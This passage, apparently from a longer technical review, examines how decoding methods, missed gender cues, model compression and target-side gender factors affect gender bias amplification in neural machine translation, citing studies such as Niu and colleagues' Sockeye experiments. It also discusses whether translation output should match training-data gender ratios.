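For the doctors, r is 60/70, so the distortion is 0.14. Multiplying by the share of sentences without a cue, 0.7, gives the overall loss of 10 points. The distortion is largest near an even split. A profession that is 51 percent masculine can gain 49 points, while one that is 98 percent masculine can gain only 2. In the binned plot, the distortion is the gap between the step and the diagonal.

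The rule assumes that r is the same in every sentence, but it usually varies with context. If half the sentences about a profession have an r of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, the training share is 60 percent masculine but the output share is only 50 percent, so the majority loses ground. Such variation can make the overall shift small. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen2.5 write stories about people in 60 occupations. The share of female protagonists was 78.6 percent with sampling and 81.7 percent when the model always took the most probable token. If the probability of a female protagonist had been the same for every prompt, the second figure would have been 100 percent.

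The rule also assumes one wording for each gender. Suppose a model gives "el doctor" a probability of 0.28, "el médico" 0.27 and "la doctora" 0.45. The masculine is more likely overall, at 0.55, but a search for the most probable translation returns the feminine. Eikema and Aziz (2020) found in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that, for whole sentences, the most probable translations account for so little of the total probability that the top one is essentially arbitrary. The rule therefore describes a tendency, and researchers have to measure how strong it is.

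### Beam search compared with sampling

Eikema and Aziz also found that translation models' probabilities reproduce various statistics of the training data well, but that the output of beam search departs from those statistics. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested this on pronouns in German-to-English translation.

One study compared beam search and sampling at equal BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Beam search normally scores much higher, so the researchers stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data. Both systems then scored 16.2. Sampling reproduced 35 percent of the human translations' uses of "she" (a recall of 0.35), and beam search reproduced 4 percent. For "her", the figures were 33 and 2 percent. Beam search had higher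 recall for male pronouns. It also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and never the reverse.

However, the two systems differ in training as well as in decoding, and short training may itself make a model favour the majority. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, found this in image classifiers. They created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, more often in one class than in the other. Early in training, the classifiers were accurate on images that fitted the majority pattern and very inaccurate on the rest, and amplification was strongest. When the class was easier to recognise than the group, early training weakened the bias instead. A translation model might likewise learn that English pronouns are mostly male before it learns when German "sie" means "she". Some of the gap between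 0.35 and 0.04 could therefore come from the short training.

Roberts and colleagues give a cleaner comparison with their fully trained models, because only the decoding changes. They varied the temperature, T, which raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. At T = 1, the system samples from the model's probabilities. At T = 0.5, odds of 6 to 1 for a masculine doctor become 36 to 1, and the feminine share falls from 14 to 3 percent. As T approaches 0, the system always chooses the most likely token.

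Lower temperatures and beam search increased the male share of pronouns in translation from German and French into English. In translation from English into German, they increased the share of the feminine pronoun "sie", which is more common in the training data than "er" ("he") because it can mean "she", "they" or the polite "you". This suggests that decoding favours the more common form, whether or not it is masculine. Many of the added uses of "sie" could be plural or polite, so the increase doesn't mean that women appeared more often.

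Research on sentence structure gives some support to the predicted peak near an even split. In *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024) trained models to translate English into French, German and Chinese. They measured how often each translation kept the English grammatical structure across a million held-out sentence pairs. In French, human translators kept it for 37.9 percent of the compared words, and beam search kept it for 44.7 percent. Sampling from the same models kept it less often than the human translators did. The excess under beam search was largest for structures that sampling kept about 40 to 50 percent of the time.

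Luo and colleagues nevertheless distinguish this from ordinary bias amplification, because beam search favoured the English structure even where translators seldom kept it. They suspect that the design of translation systems causes this. The number of alternatives could also explain part of the effect. If 40 percent of translators keep the English structure and the rest divide evenly among six others, the English structure is still the most common choice, and beam search can raise it from 40 to 100 percent. With only a masculine and a feminine form, a form used less than half the time cannot be the most common, so beam search cannot raise it in this way.

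### Cues that the model doesn't use

Missed gender cues are another cause, besides decoding. When a model misses a cue, it usually falls back on its default, which also favours the majority. If the model in the doctor example missed four of the ten feminine cues, the feminine share of the output would fall from 10 to 6 percent. Missing a masculine cue would change nothing, because the default is already masculine.

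In *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied missed cues in translation from French into English. They used 3,394 sentences of the form "La boulangère a terminé son travail" ("The baker has finished her work"). The French "son" agrees with "travail", so the system has to use the subject to choose between "his" and "her".

The model encoded the baker's gender: a simple classifier could identify it with 87.9 percent accuracy from the encoder's representations of the other French words. But the system wrote "her" in only 33 percent of the sentences where both the article and the noun were feminine, compared with "his" in 77 percent of those where both were masculine.

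The feminine article and noun in the French source made "her" much more likely, but "his" was still more likely. Without the French sentence, a language model trained on the English side of the corpus gave "his" a probability of 0.158 and "her" 0.022. That is a ratio of seven to one, although "his" was only twice as common in the training text. With the French sentence, the translation model gave "her" 0.216 and "his" 0.278.

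Wisniewski and colleagues trace this to how models learn. In standard training, the correction for a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model already gives "his" a probability of 0.9, a masculine sentence produces a correction of only 0.1, so the model learns little from it about the French subject. A feminine sentence where "her" has a probability of 0.2 produces a correction of 0.8, but such sentences are rarer. To test the explanation, they added a penalty for choosing the wrong pronoun. Accuracy on sentences with a feminine article rose by 2 to 3 points, which supports the explanation, but most of the errors remained.

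Large language models can also attend to a gender cue without using it. Manna and colleagues measured attention to feminine pronouns when models translated a profession into Italian. In the most responsive attention head, the average weight rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, its further-trained version. Translation did not improve, however. Given pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she", Llama 2 got both right for 13.1 percent of pairs and TowerBase for 12.3 percent. The instruction-tuned TowerInstruct reached 36.7 percent, although its attention weight was only slightly higher, at 0.19.

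The correct translation is often among the candidates that beam search rejects. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, kept 20 candidates for each WinoMT sentence and selected one whose gender matched the pronoun. Accuracy rose from 59.0 to 74.3 percent in German and from 46.4 to 63.5 percent in Spanish, without changing the models. These gains relied on the test set's labels for who the pronoun refers to, but software that inferred the referent gave nearly the same accuracy. Widening the beam from 4 to 20 candidates without selecting by gender slightly lowered accuracy, because a wider search doesn't help when the model ranks the wrong gender first.

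Selection also fails when no candidate is correct. Staliūnaitė and colleagues sampled Russian translations of the sentence about a mechanic referred to as "she" and found no feminine forms.

### Rare forms, little data and faster models

Cues work less well with rare nouns. In the French test, "her" was more likely than "his" (0.315 against 0.232) when the system's software kept a feminine profession noun as a single token, but "his" was more likely (0.289 against 0.176) when the software split the noun into four or more tokens. As in the WinoMT study of split words, the nouns' rarity may matter more than the splitting.

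Mathematical work on simpler models suggests why rarity matters. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show in *When majority rules, minority loses* that standard training can produce a model that has learned little beyond the majority's traits, and derive a minimum for the extra training needed to learn more. Leino and colleagues found that training on scarce data can make linear classifiers rely too heavily on weak clues. If more of these clues point to one class, predictions shift towards it, even when both classes are equally common.

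Amplification doesn't fall steadily as training data grows. Hall and colleagues trained their image classifiers on 10 to 100 percent of a data set. Amplification was low with the least data, rose with somewhat more, and then fell again. They suggest that a classifier with very few examples memorises quirks of its data and never learns the general bias that it could amplify. Such a classifier is also the least accurate, so low amplification alone doesn't show that a model is good. If translation follows the same pattern, professions with a moderate number of examples could be distorted more than the rarest ones, but nobody has tested this with real professions.

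Model size also had an uneven effect, as the smallest and largest classifiers amplified more than those in between. Developers often shrink or simplify translation models to make them faster. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects gender in translations of sentences with a clear cue, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" The table gives their results for English–German, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns show the percentage of correct genders for women and men in stereotypically male jobs.

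| Model | BLEU | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with beam search | 27.2 | 31.6 | 74.2 |
| Greedy search (one candidate) | 26.7 | 29.7 | 73.5 |
| Simplified attention in the decoder | 27.1 | 23.9 | 75.3 |
| Fewer decoder layers, more encoder layers | 27.1 | 26.5 | 73.8 |
| Parameters stored in 8 bits | 26.1 | 24.6 | 71.3 |
| Fastest combination | 24.7 | 14.8 | 70.3 |

The fastest combination cut decoding time by 80 percent and BLEU by 9 percent, but accuracy for women in these jobs fell by more than half. With simplified attention alone, BLEU hardly changed, but accuracy for women fell by almost 8 points. BLEU can fail to reflect this drop because a gender error may change only a word or two.

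The fastest combination also lowered accuracy for men in stereotypically female jobs, from 52.3 to 36.7 percent. The compressed models therefore seem to rely more on job stereotypes, not only on a general masculine default. Greedy search did the least harm, and in Spanish it slightly improved accuracy for women in stereotypically male jobs. That makes sense because greedy search and beam search both look for a high-probability translation. Switching between them leaves the model's ranking of the genders unchanged.

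### What sampling costs

Sampling would remove the distortion that decoding adds, but it produces much worse translations. Roberts and colleagues' fully trained model scored about 14 BLEU points higher with search than with sampling. Small risks add up over a sentence. If each token has a 2 percent chance of being a bad choice, a 25-token sentence has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one.

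Sampling also scores lower on gender when the metric compares the output with one human translation. In the 70 doctor sentences without a cue, always choosing the masculine matches the translator's choice 60 times. Sampling matches it about 53 times, because the chance of a match is (6/7)² + (1/7)², or 0.755. Selecting a decoding method by BLEU therefore favors methods that exaggerate the majority gender.

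Intermediate decoding settings exclude the least probable tokens and sample from the rest. This improves quality but makes the output more like that of search-based decoding. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports this trade-off for English–Swahili with both 100,000 and one million sentences.

Another option is to sample many translations and keep the one that an automatic quality metric scores highest. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, did this with 50 samples per sentence from TowerInstruct, translating gender-ambiguous sentences into six languages. They measured gender skew on a scale where 0 means that masculine and feminine forms are equally common and negative scores mean a masculine skew. Greedy search scored −45.7, selection with CometKiwi 22 scored −46.8, and selection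 with the larger CometKiwi 23 XXL scored −43.5. Selecting with either metric slightly improved translation quality.

Zaranis and colleagues attribute the difference to bias in the metrics. When a source has no gender cue, most metrics score a masculine translation above an equally good feminine one, a result that *FairQE* (2026) also reports for most of its language pairs. But this explanation doesn't fit their own tests well, because CometKiwi 23 XXL had a stronger masculine bias than CometKiwi 22, yet it reduced the skew. They don't report results for a random choice from the 50 samples, which would have separated the effect of sampling from that of the metric. *When is more search useful?* (2026) studies the same family of methods but leaves their interaction with gender bias to future work.

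A more targeted solution is to sample only the gender. Che and colleagues developed one for diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a text in varying order instead of writing from left to right. By default, one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank and keeps those with the highest probability. If "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4, it is less likely to keep a drawn "she" than a drawn "he". Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier option by about 2.3, which reduces a 40 percent option to 22 percent. Speed again made the skew worse. For occupations that were balanced according to the model, 55 percent of protagonists were male when it filled one blank at a time and 80 percent when it filled four.

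Their remedy is to draw the protagonist's gender at random according to the model's probabilities and insert the pronoun before generating anything else. Any decoding method can then generate the rest, including one that always picks the most likely word. The gender shares followed the model's probabilities, and the stories were more fluent than with the default method.

A translation system could do the same by drawing "el" or "la" at random, according to the model's probabilities, and using beam search for the rest of the sentence. For the 70 doctor sentences without a cue, this would give ten feminine translations on average, as in the training data. Sentences with a cue would need separate treatment. If an imperfect model gives "la" a probability of 0.6 when the source sentence contains "she", drawing the article at random would be wrong 40 percent of the time, while choosing the more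 likely article would always be right.

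## How do target-side gender factors work, and how much do they help?

Target factors change how a model is trained, whereas changing the decoding method leaves its probabilities as they are. With target factors, the model learns to predict a gender label along with each French token. When Niu and colleagues tried this, the model's gender ratios for professions came slightly closer to those in the training data, and it translated professions more accurately in sentences with a pronoun. Overall translation quality stayed the same. Their evidence that target factors improve faithfulness is stronger for capital letters, because they could set that training ratio themselves.

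### From taking words apart to labelling them

Factored translation began as a way to cope with scarce data. A corpus might contain "chanteur" a thousand times and "chanteuses" twice, and a system that treats them as unrelated words learns nothing about the second from the first. In *Factored Translation Models*, Koehn and Hoang (2007) added annotations to each word in phrase-based systems, which built translations from short stretches of text in the corpus. A system could then use information such as a word's dictionary form and grammatical labels as well as its spelling.

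García-Martínez, Barrault and Bougares (2016), in *Factored Neural Machine Translation*, applied the idea to neural translation from English into French. At each step, one output layer of their network predicted a lemma (the dictionary form of a word), and another predicted a tag that combined part of speech, tense, person, gender and number. For "devient" ("becomes"), the lemma is "devenir" and the tag is "vP3#s", which means a present-tense verb in the third person singular, with gender irrelevant. Separate software then combined the lemma and tag into a word. With 30,000 lemmas and 142 tags, the system could produce 172,000 different words. It left 784 words of the test set unknown, compared with 1,775 for an ordinary system. BLEU scores were nearly the same (34.80 and 34.88).

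Target-side factors can also handle capitalisation. In *Novel Applications of Factored Neural Machine Translation*, Wilken and Matusov (2019) had a model predict each German token in lowercase, plus a tag for its capitalisation. With 23 million sentence pairs, BLEU on the 2019 news test was 37.4 with or without the tag. With only 500,000 pairs, the tag raised it from 25.2 to 26.0, but made no difference on the 2017 test. Wilken and Matusov suspect that an ordinary model learns the connection between "treffen" and "Treffen" without the tag, given enough examples. By analogy, gender tags should help most with professions that are rare in the corpus.

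In both of these systems the tag helps determine the word, but in the French experiment the model still writes "chanteuse" in full, with the tag "feminine" beside it, and the system can discard the tag without losing anything. The tag can only improve the choice between "chanteur" and "chanteuse" by changing what the model learns or by influencing later steps.

The tags could also go into the text itself. Nadejde, Reddy and colleagues, in *Predicting Target Language CCG Supertags Improves Neural Machine Translation*, interleaved the target words with tags for their syntactic role. This can give similar translation quality, according to Niu and colleagues, but it makes the sequence longer. Pal, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Isochronous Machine Translation with Target Factors and Auxiliary Counters*, compared the two arrangements in a film-dubbing system that predicts speech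 sounds and their durations. Moving the durations from the sequence into a target factor raised BLEU from 32.0 to 33.8 and slightly improved the timing.

### Tags, output layers and loss weights

Niu and colleagues used spaCy, a language-analysis program, to tag every word on the French side of their corpus as masculine, feminine or unknown. Each subword token gets the tag of its word. Words for objects are tagged too, such as "table" (feminine) and "livre" ("book", masculine). Articles and adjectives can also carry a gender, so much of what the model learns to predict must be the arbitrary gender of things.

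At each step the decoder has an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises the English sentence and the French written so far. One output layer turns this state into probabilities for the next token, and a second turns it into probabilities for the three tags. The decoder then adds the token's embedding to the tag's and uses the sum as input for the next step. García-Martínez and colleagues had tried such a sum in their own system. Compared with feeding back the lemma alone, it raised the BLEU score for the tag sequence from 42.72 to 44.46 and slightly lowered the score for the words, from 34.80 to 34.48.

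For a word y with two factors, the token f₁ and the tag f₂, the factorised probability at position t is

P(yₜ | x) = P(f₁,ₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x) × P(f₂,ₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x)

where x is the source sentence and y₍<ₜ₎ is everything before position t. Taken literally, this formula lets the two layers choose independently, which would cause trouble. If the next word is equally likely to be "table" or "livre", the tags "feminine" and "masculine" are equally likely as well, and independent choices would clash half the time. Sockeye, the toolkit behind the experiment, avoids this by moving the tags back one step, so that the model predicts the tag for a token only after that token has become part of its input. Writing w for tokens and g for gender tags, the probability of a whole translation with its tags becomes

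P(w, g | x) = ∏ₜ P(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, g₍<ₜ₋₁₎, x) × P(gₜ₋₁ | w₍<ₜ₎, g₍<ₜ₋₁₎, x)

with a filler in place of the tag at the first step, and an extra step at the end for the last tag. Both factors in the product have the same conditions because both output layers read the same state. The training loss adds up the errors of the two layers:

loss = −Σ log P(token) − λ Σ log P(tag)

Niu and colleagues don't state the weight λ, which determines how much the tags count, but it was probably 1 for the French model. The toolkit paper they cite, *The Sockeye 2 Neural Machine Translation Toolkit at AMTA 2020* (Domhan, Denkowski and colleagues, 2020), describes factors only on the source side. *Sockeye 3* (Hieber, Denkowski and colleagues, 2022) describes target factors but gives no weight. The toolkit's documentation, *A toolkit for neural sequence-to-sequence transduction* (AWS Labs), lists a setting that controls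 the weight. *Out-of-memory when using target factors* (AmitMY, 2024), a user's fault report, includes a training log with a weight of 1.0 where the user had chosen none. Pal and colleagues also describe the default as a plain sum. The estimate of λ = 1 assumes that Niu and colleagues kept the default and that it was the same in 2021.

The weight can matter a good deal. The dubbing system was at first also trained to predict counters for the time remaining, even though nothing used the predictions. Setting the counters' weights to zero raised translation quality by 4.2 BLEU, so an extra task can evidently take up capacity the model needs for translation. A tag with three values is a much lighter load than a set of running counters, and the French model's BLEU hardly changed, but Niu and colleagues report only one version of the model. A larger λ might have improved faithfulness more, or begun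 to lower translation quality.

### "Chanteuse" in two pieces

Suppose that the software splits "chanteuse" into "chant" and "euse", and "chanteur" into "chant" and "eur". Translating "singer" as "chanteuse" then takes three steps:

| Step | Input token | Input tag | Predicted token | Predicted tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start marker | Filler | chant | Filler |
| 2 | chant | Filler | euse | Feminine (for "chant") |
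| 3 | euse | Feminine (for "chant") | End marker | Feminine (for "euse") |

The second step matters most because the model chooses between "eur" and "euse" there. The decoder has written "chant", which fits either gender, and must now predict the ending and the tag for "chant" together. The tag layer does not receive the ending as input, so the decoder can get the tag right only if its state already encodes the gender when it chooses the ending.

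This suggests why factors could help, but the explanation is inferred from the order of Sockeye's predictions, and Niu and colleagues did not test it. Suppose that during training the correct translation is "chanteuse" and the model gives both "euse" and the feminine tag a probability of 0.2. The token adds −log 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss, and with λ = 1 the tag adds another 1.61. Each output layer sends back a correction proportional to 1 − 0.2, so the state receives two corrections towards the feminine instead of one. The tag's correction may also generalise better across professions, because the model has to learn the many French feminine endings ("euse", "trice", "ière") as different tokens, while they all share a single tag.

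This helps much less when the noun is not split. The model chooses "chanteuse" in one step and predicts its tag in the next, when the word is already in the input and the tag is nearly certain, so predicting the tag teaches the model little about which form to choose. The same is true after a gendered article such as "la", which already shows the noun's gender. The effect should therefore be strongest for split nouns with no such article in front of them, as in "les chanteuses" or "Marie est chanteuse". The 353 test professions have no articles, so the effect should be easier to find there, and comparing the split professions with the unsplit ones would be a simple test of the explanation.

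The predicted tag itself cannot influence the ending, because the decoder receives the tag for "chant" only at step 3, after choosing "euse". Wilken and Matusov's system instead predicts each token and its tag in the same step, uses both scores in beam search and feeds both back to the decoder together. With gender tags, such a system could predict "feminine" right after "chant" and then choose a matching ending. According to AWS Labs, Sockeye leaves target factors out of beam search and takes the most probable tag at each step.

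Factors also don't change the goal of training. The token loss and the tag loss are both lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the training data, so factors can only help a model that hasn't already learned those shares exactly. They don't stop a decoder from always choosing the more likely form.

### From nineteen points to eighteen

With target factors, the mean squared error of the binned comparison fell by 11 percent, from 0.037 to about 0.033. This means the typical gap per bin fell only from about 19 percentage points to about 18. About four professions switching gender in the output, in bins 0.2 from the diagonal, could account for that change. Without repeated training runs, nobody can tell whether the tags caused it or whether it was chance variation between runs.

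The lower error also doesn't show whether the model with factors chose the masculine more or less often than the ordinary model, or whether its probabilities became better or only more erratic. Calculating gender preferences from the same scores would help settle this.

The measured gender preference would then depend on whether the scores of the French forms included the tag probabilities, which Niu and colleagues don't specify. In the example of "chant", a model that gives the masculine a probability of 0.8 and the feminine 0.2 has odds of 4 to 1. If the score also multiplied in the probability of the tag, the odds would become 16 to 1. The majority choice would be the same, but the gender preference would rise from 0.80 to 0.94, and a model that had learned the training ratio exactly would appear to exaggerate it. A repeat of the experiment should score the words alone.

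The two models translated ordinary text equally well. On news articles from 2014, the ordinary model scored 36.6 BLEU and the model with factors scored 36.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Any changes the factors made to gender therefore did not come from better translation in general.

### Professions with a pronoun

The effect on WinoMT was larger, though Niu and colleagues put these results in an appendix and call them preliminary. The first two rows are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the last two are percentages of correct genders.

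| WinoMT, English–French | Ordinary model | With target factors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine (F1) | 62.2 | 64.4 | +2.2 |
| Feminine (F1) | 53.3 | 61.3 | +8.0 |
| Sentences that match stereotypes | 70.6 | 77.3 | +6.7 |
| Sentences that go against stereotypes | 44.7 | 48.2 | +3.5 |

All four scores improved, the feminine score most. The gap between the masculine and feminine scores shrank from 8.9 to 3.1 points. But the gap between sentences that match job stereotypes and sentences that go against them grew from 25.9 to 29.1 points, and the model still got fewer than half of the latter right, such as those about female mechanics and male nurses. Eluz and colleagues also saw the first gap shrink and the second grow in German and Spanish after training on balanced sentences. The reason may again be that feminine forms went mainly to stereotypically female jobs, but checking this would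 require separate scores for the four combinations of gender and job, which the results don't include.

These figures measure whether the gender is correct, not how closely the output matches a profession's overall gender ratio. Niu and colleagues connect the two by suggesting that the model better preserves the gender distribution associated with each context. They think the loss for the gender tags leads the model to attend more to the context, which helps it identify who is male or female. They left testing this to future work.

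This explanation calls for caution because more attention to a pronoun does not guarantee a better translation, as the comparison of Llama 2 with TowerBase showed. A model can also lower its tag loss by using any clue that predicts gender, whether a pronoun or the profession itself. If nurses are mostly feminine in the corpus, the model can rely on the word "nurse", which would help with sentences that match stereotypes and hurt with the others. The results seem to reflect both somewhat better use of pronouns and somewhat stronger reliance on the profession. Measuring how the tags change the effect of swapping "he" and "she" in otherwise identical sentences would separate the two.

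The tags might help less in a model with a deeper decoder. Both French models had 20 encoder layers and only 2 decoder layers. Domhan and colleagues recommend this arrangement because it translates about twice as fast as the standard 6 of each, with similar BLEU. In speed tests by Renduchintala and colleagues, however, a similar shift of layers made translations of women in stereotypically male jobs less accurate. Some of the improvement from the tags could come from correcting this weakness.

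### Capital letters, with the ratio set in advance

Researchers can't control how often French translators write a feminine form such as "chanteuse", and counting these forms is error-prone. Capitalization is easier to control. The uppercasing preservation ratio is the share of all-capitals source sentences whose translations are also in all capitals, and it corresponds to the training masculine ratio for professions. In ParaCrawl's English–German data, the ratio is only 1.8 percent, based on some 16,000 all-capitals English sentences. For German into French, it is about 19 percent.

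Niu and colleagues took 5 million English–German pairs, put all of the text in lowercase, and then put the English side of 2 percent of the pairs, about 100,000, in capitals. For these pairs they also capitalised a fixed share of the German translations: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. They trained a separate model for each share under each of four settings:

| Setting | Case tags on the English input | Case tags predicted for the German output |
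|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Source only | Yes | No |
| Target only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

The 24 models then translated a news test set that was entirely in capitals. The researchers measured the share of uppercase tokens in the output and a BLEU score that ignores case. In the two settings with target factors, the uppercase share was closer to the share in training than it was without them. The BLEU score was also steady across all six ratios, but only with target factors.

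This is better evidence than the French comparison. The researchers knew the true ratio because they had set it, so it could not be distorted by counting a word that meant "stove" as a cook. The test sentences were in capitals, like the training sentences that defined the ratio. The result also held for ratios from 0 to 100 percent, whereas the French professions come from one corpus in which nearly all of them lean toward the same gender.

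If the researchers capitalised the German translations at random, a model that learned the training share exactly and always chose the likelier option would match that share only at 0 and 100 percent. Its output would jump from no capitals at a training share of 40 percent to all capitals at 60 percent. An output share near 40 percent then means that the model's probabilities vary between sentences or words, although nothing in the training data justifies this variation. The results at the two ends are therefore easier to interpret than those in the middle. Niu and colleagues plot the shares but don't summarise the gaps in a number.

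The experiment's implications for gender are also limited because the case tag determines how a word appears, whereas the gender tag accompanies a word that is already masculine or feminine. A model without target factors has to treat "neural" and "NEURAL" as unrelated strings, and uppercase strings are rare in its training data. With target factors, it writes "neural" plus the tag "uppercase", so everything it has learned about the lowercase word applies to both. A closer counterpart for gender would be a system like García-Martínez and colleagues', in which the tag determines the form of the noun.

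The other 48 models tested data augmentation, which means adding specially prepared examples to the training data. The researchers kept the original capitalisation of the 5 million pairs and added copies of some pairs with both sides in capitals. Each of the four settings had twelve models, one with no added copies and eleven with amounts that doubled at each step from 0.03 percent of the corpus (about 1,600 pairs) to 32 percent (1.6 million).

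Models with target factors needed only a small number of added pairs to learn to keep the capitals, while models with source factors alone needed the most. In the two settings without target factors, even the smallest amount of added data damaged the wording of the translations. Niu and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that these models quickly learn to write uppercase tokens but have seen too few of them to use them well. In support, they found that the average embeddings of uppercase and lowercase tokens became more similar as more data was added.

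Models with tags on both sides learned the German capitalisation rule rather than copying the case of the English, and the added uppercase text did not disrupt this. German capitalises all nouns and English does not, so a model that copied case would capitalise too few words. On 4,403 test sentences in which the German side had four times as many capitalised tokens as the English, all 48 models capitalised about 30.4 percent of their output, with almost identical BLEU scores.

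For gender, the equivalent of the first experiment would be to take training sentences without a gender cue and rewrite their translations so that the masculine share is exactly 0, 20, 40 percent and so on. This is harder than changing letters to capitals because articles, adjectives and some verb forms have to agree with the noun. A control model trained with tags for something unrelated to gender, such as tense, would also be useful. If it improved as much as the model with gender tags, the benefit would come from having a second task of any kind.

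### Repeats and extensions since 2021

Hieber and colleagues repeated part of the work on capital letters in 2022, with target factors in a new version of Sockeye. They added uppercase copies of 1 percent of the training pairs and tested two language pairs. These are the BLEU scores for their standard model:

| Languages | Setting | Ordinary text | Text in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | No factors | 35.64 | 25.94 |
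| English–German | Source factors | 35.52 | 28.85 |
| English–German | Source and target factors | 35.18 | 33.47 |
| Russian–English | No factors | 32.99 | 24.47 |
| Russian–English | Source factors | 32.82 | 25.87 |
| Russian–English | Source and target factors | 33.18 | 31.39 |

Adding target factors to source factors gained 4.6 points on German text in capitals and 5.5 points on English, with little change on ordinary text. A second model design gave similar gains. These results confirm that target factors help a model use a small amount of added data. Hieber and colleagues did not test faithfulness, because they did not vary the preservation ratio or report the share of capitals in the output. The two studies also aren't independent, because Niu, Mathur and Currey, all at Amazon, worked on both.

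Pal and colleagues' 2023 dubbing system used target factors for duration, and they mention gender only as an earlier use of the method. Their results show that a factor can carry detailed information alongside the words. But matching the correct duration for each film scene is a different task from reproducing a ratio.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the French gender comparison with new training runs, another language or another tag weight. The explanation for the WinoMT gains also seems untested. Repeating the comparison would not be difficult, since Niu and colleagues released their list of professions with the French translations, and both ParaCrawl and Sockeye are public.

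The experiment is still relevant despite newer models. In 2026, Manna and colleagues found that the large language models they tested did not generally get more genders right on WinoMT than older, much smaller encoder-decoder systems. It is unknown whether predicting gender tags during training would help a large language model.

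## Is matching the training data the right aim?

A model that matches its training data perfectly also keeps the skew of that data. Suppose a profession appears 950 times in the masculine and 50 times in the feminine, a training masculine ratio of 0.95. A model that has learned this ratio exactly has a gender preference of 0.95. With beam search, it uses the masculine in every sentence without a gender cue. Even with sampling, about 95 in 100 translations of such sentences are masculine.

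At best, target factors bring a model's preference closer to the training data's 0.95, which can raise or lower the feminine share. If an ordinary model has a preference of 0.99, moving to 0.95 raises the feminine share from 1 to 5 percent, but if it starts at 0.85, the same share falls from 15 to 5 percent. In both cases the model matches the data more closely, but the data remains as skewed as before.

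### What the output could match

Matching the training data spares developers from deciding what the right ratio is. It also preserves the habits of human translators, including the generic masculines that many readers expect. But Niu and colleagues themselves describe parallel corpora as largely opportunistic collections, in which an attribute such as gender can be over- or under-represented. A ratio of 0.95 may only reflect which websites were crawled.

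Workforce statistics are a standard outside the corpus that anyone can check. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) compared the English pronouns Google Translate chose for Hungarian sentences about occupations with employment figures and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians see as masculine or feminine. The translations matched the survey more closely than the employment figures, so the same output looks more or less biased depending on the standard.

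Equal shares have a simple argument in their favour. If a sentence gives no gender, nothing in it favours a man over a woman, and an even split would end the pattern of male doctors and female nurses. However, an even split produces many individual errors. Suppose that 100 people in the profession, 95 men and 5 women, each translate a sentence about themselves that has no cue:

| Output | Men given the wrong form | Women given the wrong form | Total errors |
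|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Random draw, 95% masculine | 4.75 | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| Random draw, 50% masculine | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |

The faithful random draw still gives 95 percent of the women the wrong form and makes almost twice as many errors in total as a system that always writes the masculine. The even split helps the women most, but half of the men get the wrong form. Each of these users needs one correct translation, but a ratio can only describe many translations together.

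Following the gender stated in the source is the least disputed aim, because a reader can check it sentence by sentence, but it gives no guidance for the 100 sentences above. Staliūnaitė and colleagues warn that accuracy scores on ambiguous WinoMT sentences have no clear meaning, because the correct answer in the key is mostly a neutral form, which is seldom used for people in the target languages. Their Russian scores on these sentences were higher only because the software classed masculine forms as neutral.

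On a test set balanced by gender, aiming for correct genders can also look like aiming for equal shares. Saunders and Byrne say that the ratio of masculine to feminine translations on WinoMT should be close to 1. WinoMT has about as many sentences about women as about men, so a system that gets every gender right will have a ratio near 1.

A system that offers several forms, or a neutral one, doesn't have to guess a person's gender. *FairTranslate* (2025), which presents an English–French test set, argues for translating "nurse" in three ways, as "infirmier", "infirmière" and an inclusive form such as "infirmier.ière". Offering several translations works best when someone is there to choose one, but a film subtitle needs a single text.

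### Faithfulness as a way to steer a model

Niu and colleagues value faithfulness mainly because it lets developers control a model's output through its training data. Developers who want different output often change the data and assume the model will reproduce the new distribution. If the output exaggerates the change or doesn't reflect it, they can't predict the result. With a faithful model, a developer who wanted a ratio of 0.6 in the output could train on data with that ratio. By this argument, even someone who dislikes the current corpus should want a faithful model.

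The evidence that target factors make a model respond more predictably to changes in its training data comes from letter case, where models with these factors needed only a few added sentence pairs to learn to keep capitals. For gender, Niu and colleagues compared two models on one unaltered corpus, so they did not test whether the same holds when the corpus's gender ratio changes.

Saunders and Byrne's experiments show that ordinary models can respond unpredictably to gender-balanced training data. They took the training sentences with English words such as "he" or "woman", swapped the genders, and had their existing model translate the swapped sentences. They then continued training the model on both the original and swapped sentences. WinoMT accuracy rose from 60.1 to 64.0 percent in German and from 49.6 to 52.8 in Spanish, but fell from 51.3 to 48.3 in Hebrew. Even the best models trained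 on such data wrote at least two masculine forms for each feminine one.

The new data may have been less balanced than they looked. The English side had equal numbers of male and female words, but the existing model produced the new translations and could have defaulted to masculine forms. Saunders and Byrne suspect this because accuracy gaps between men and women widened when they trained on the model's own translations of the unswapped sentences. None of these models had target factors, so Niu and colleagues' argument remains untested for gender.

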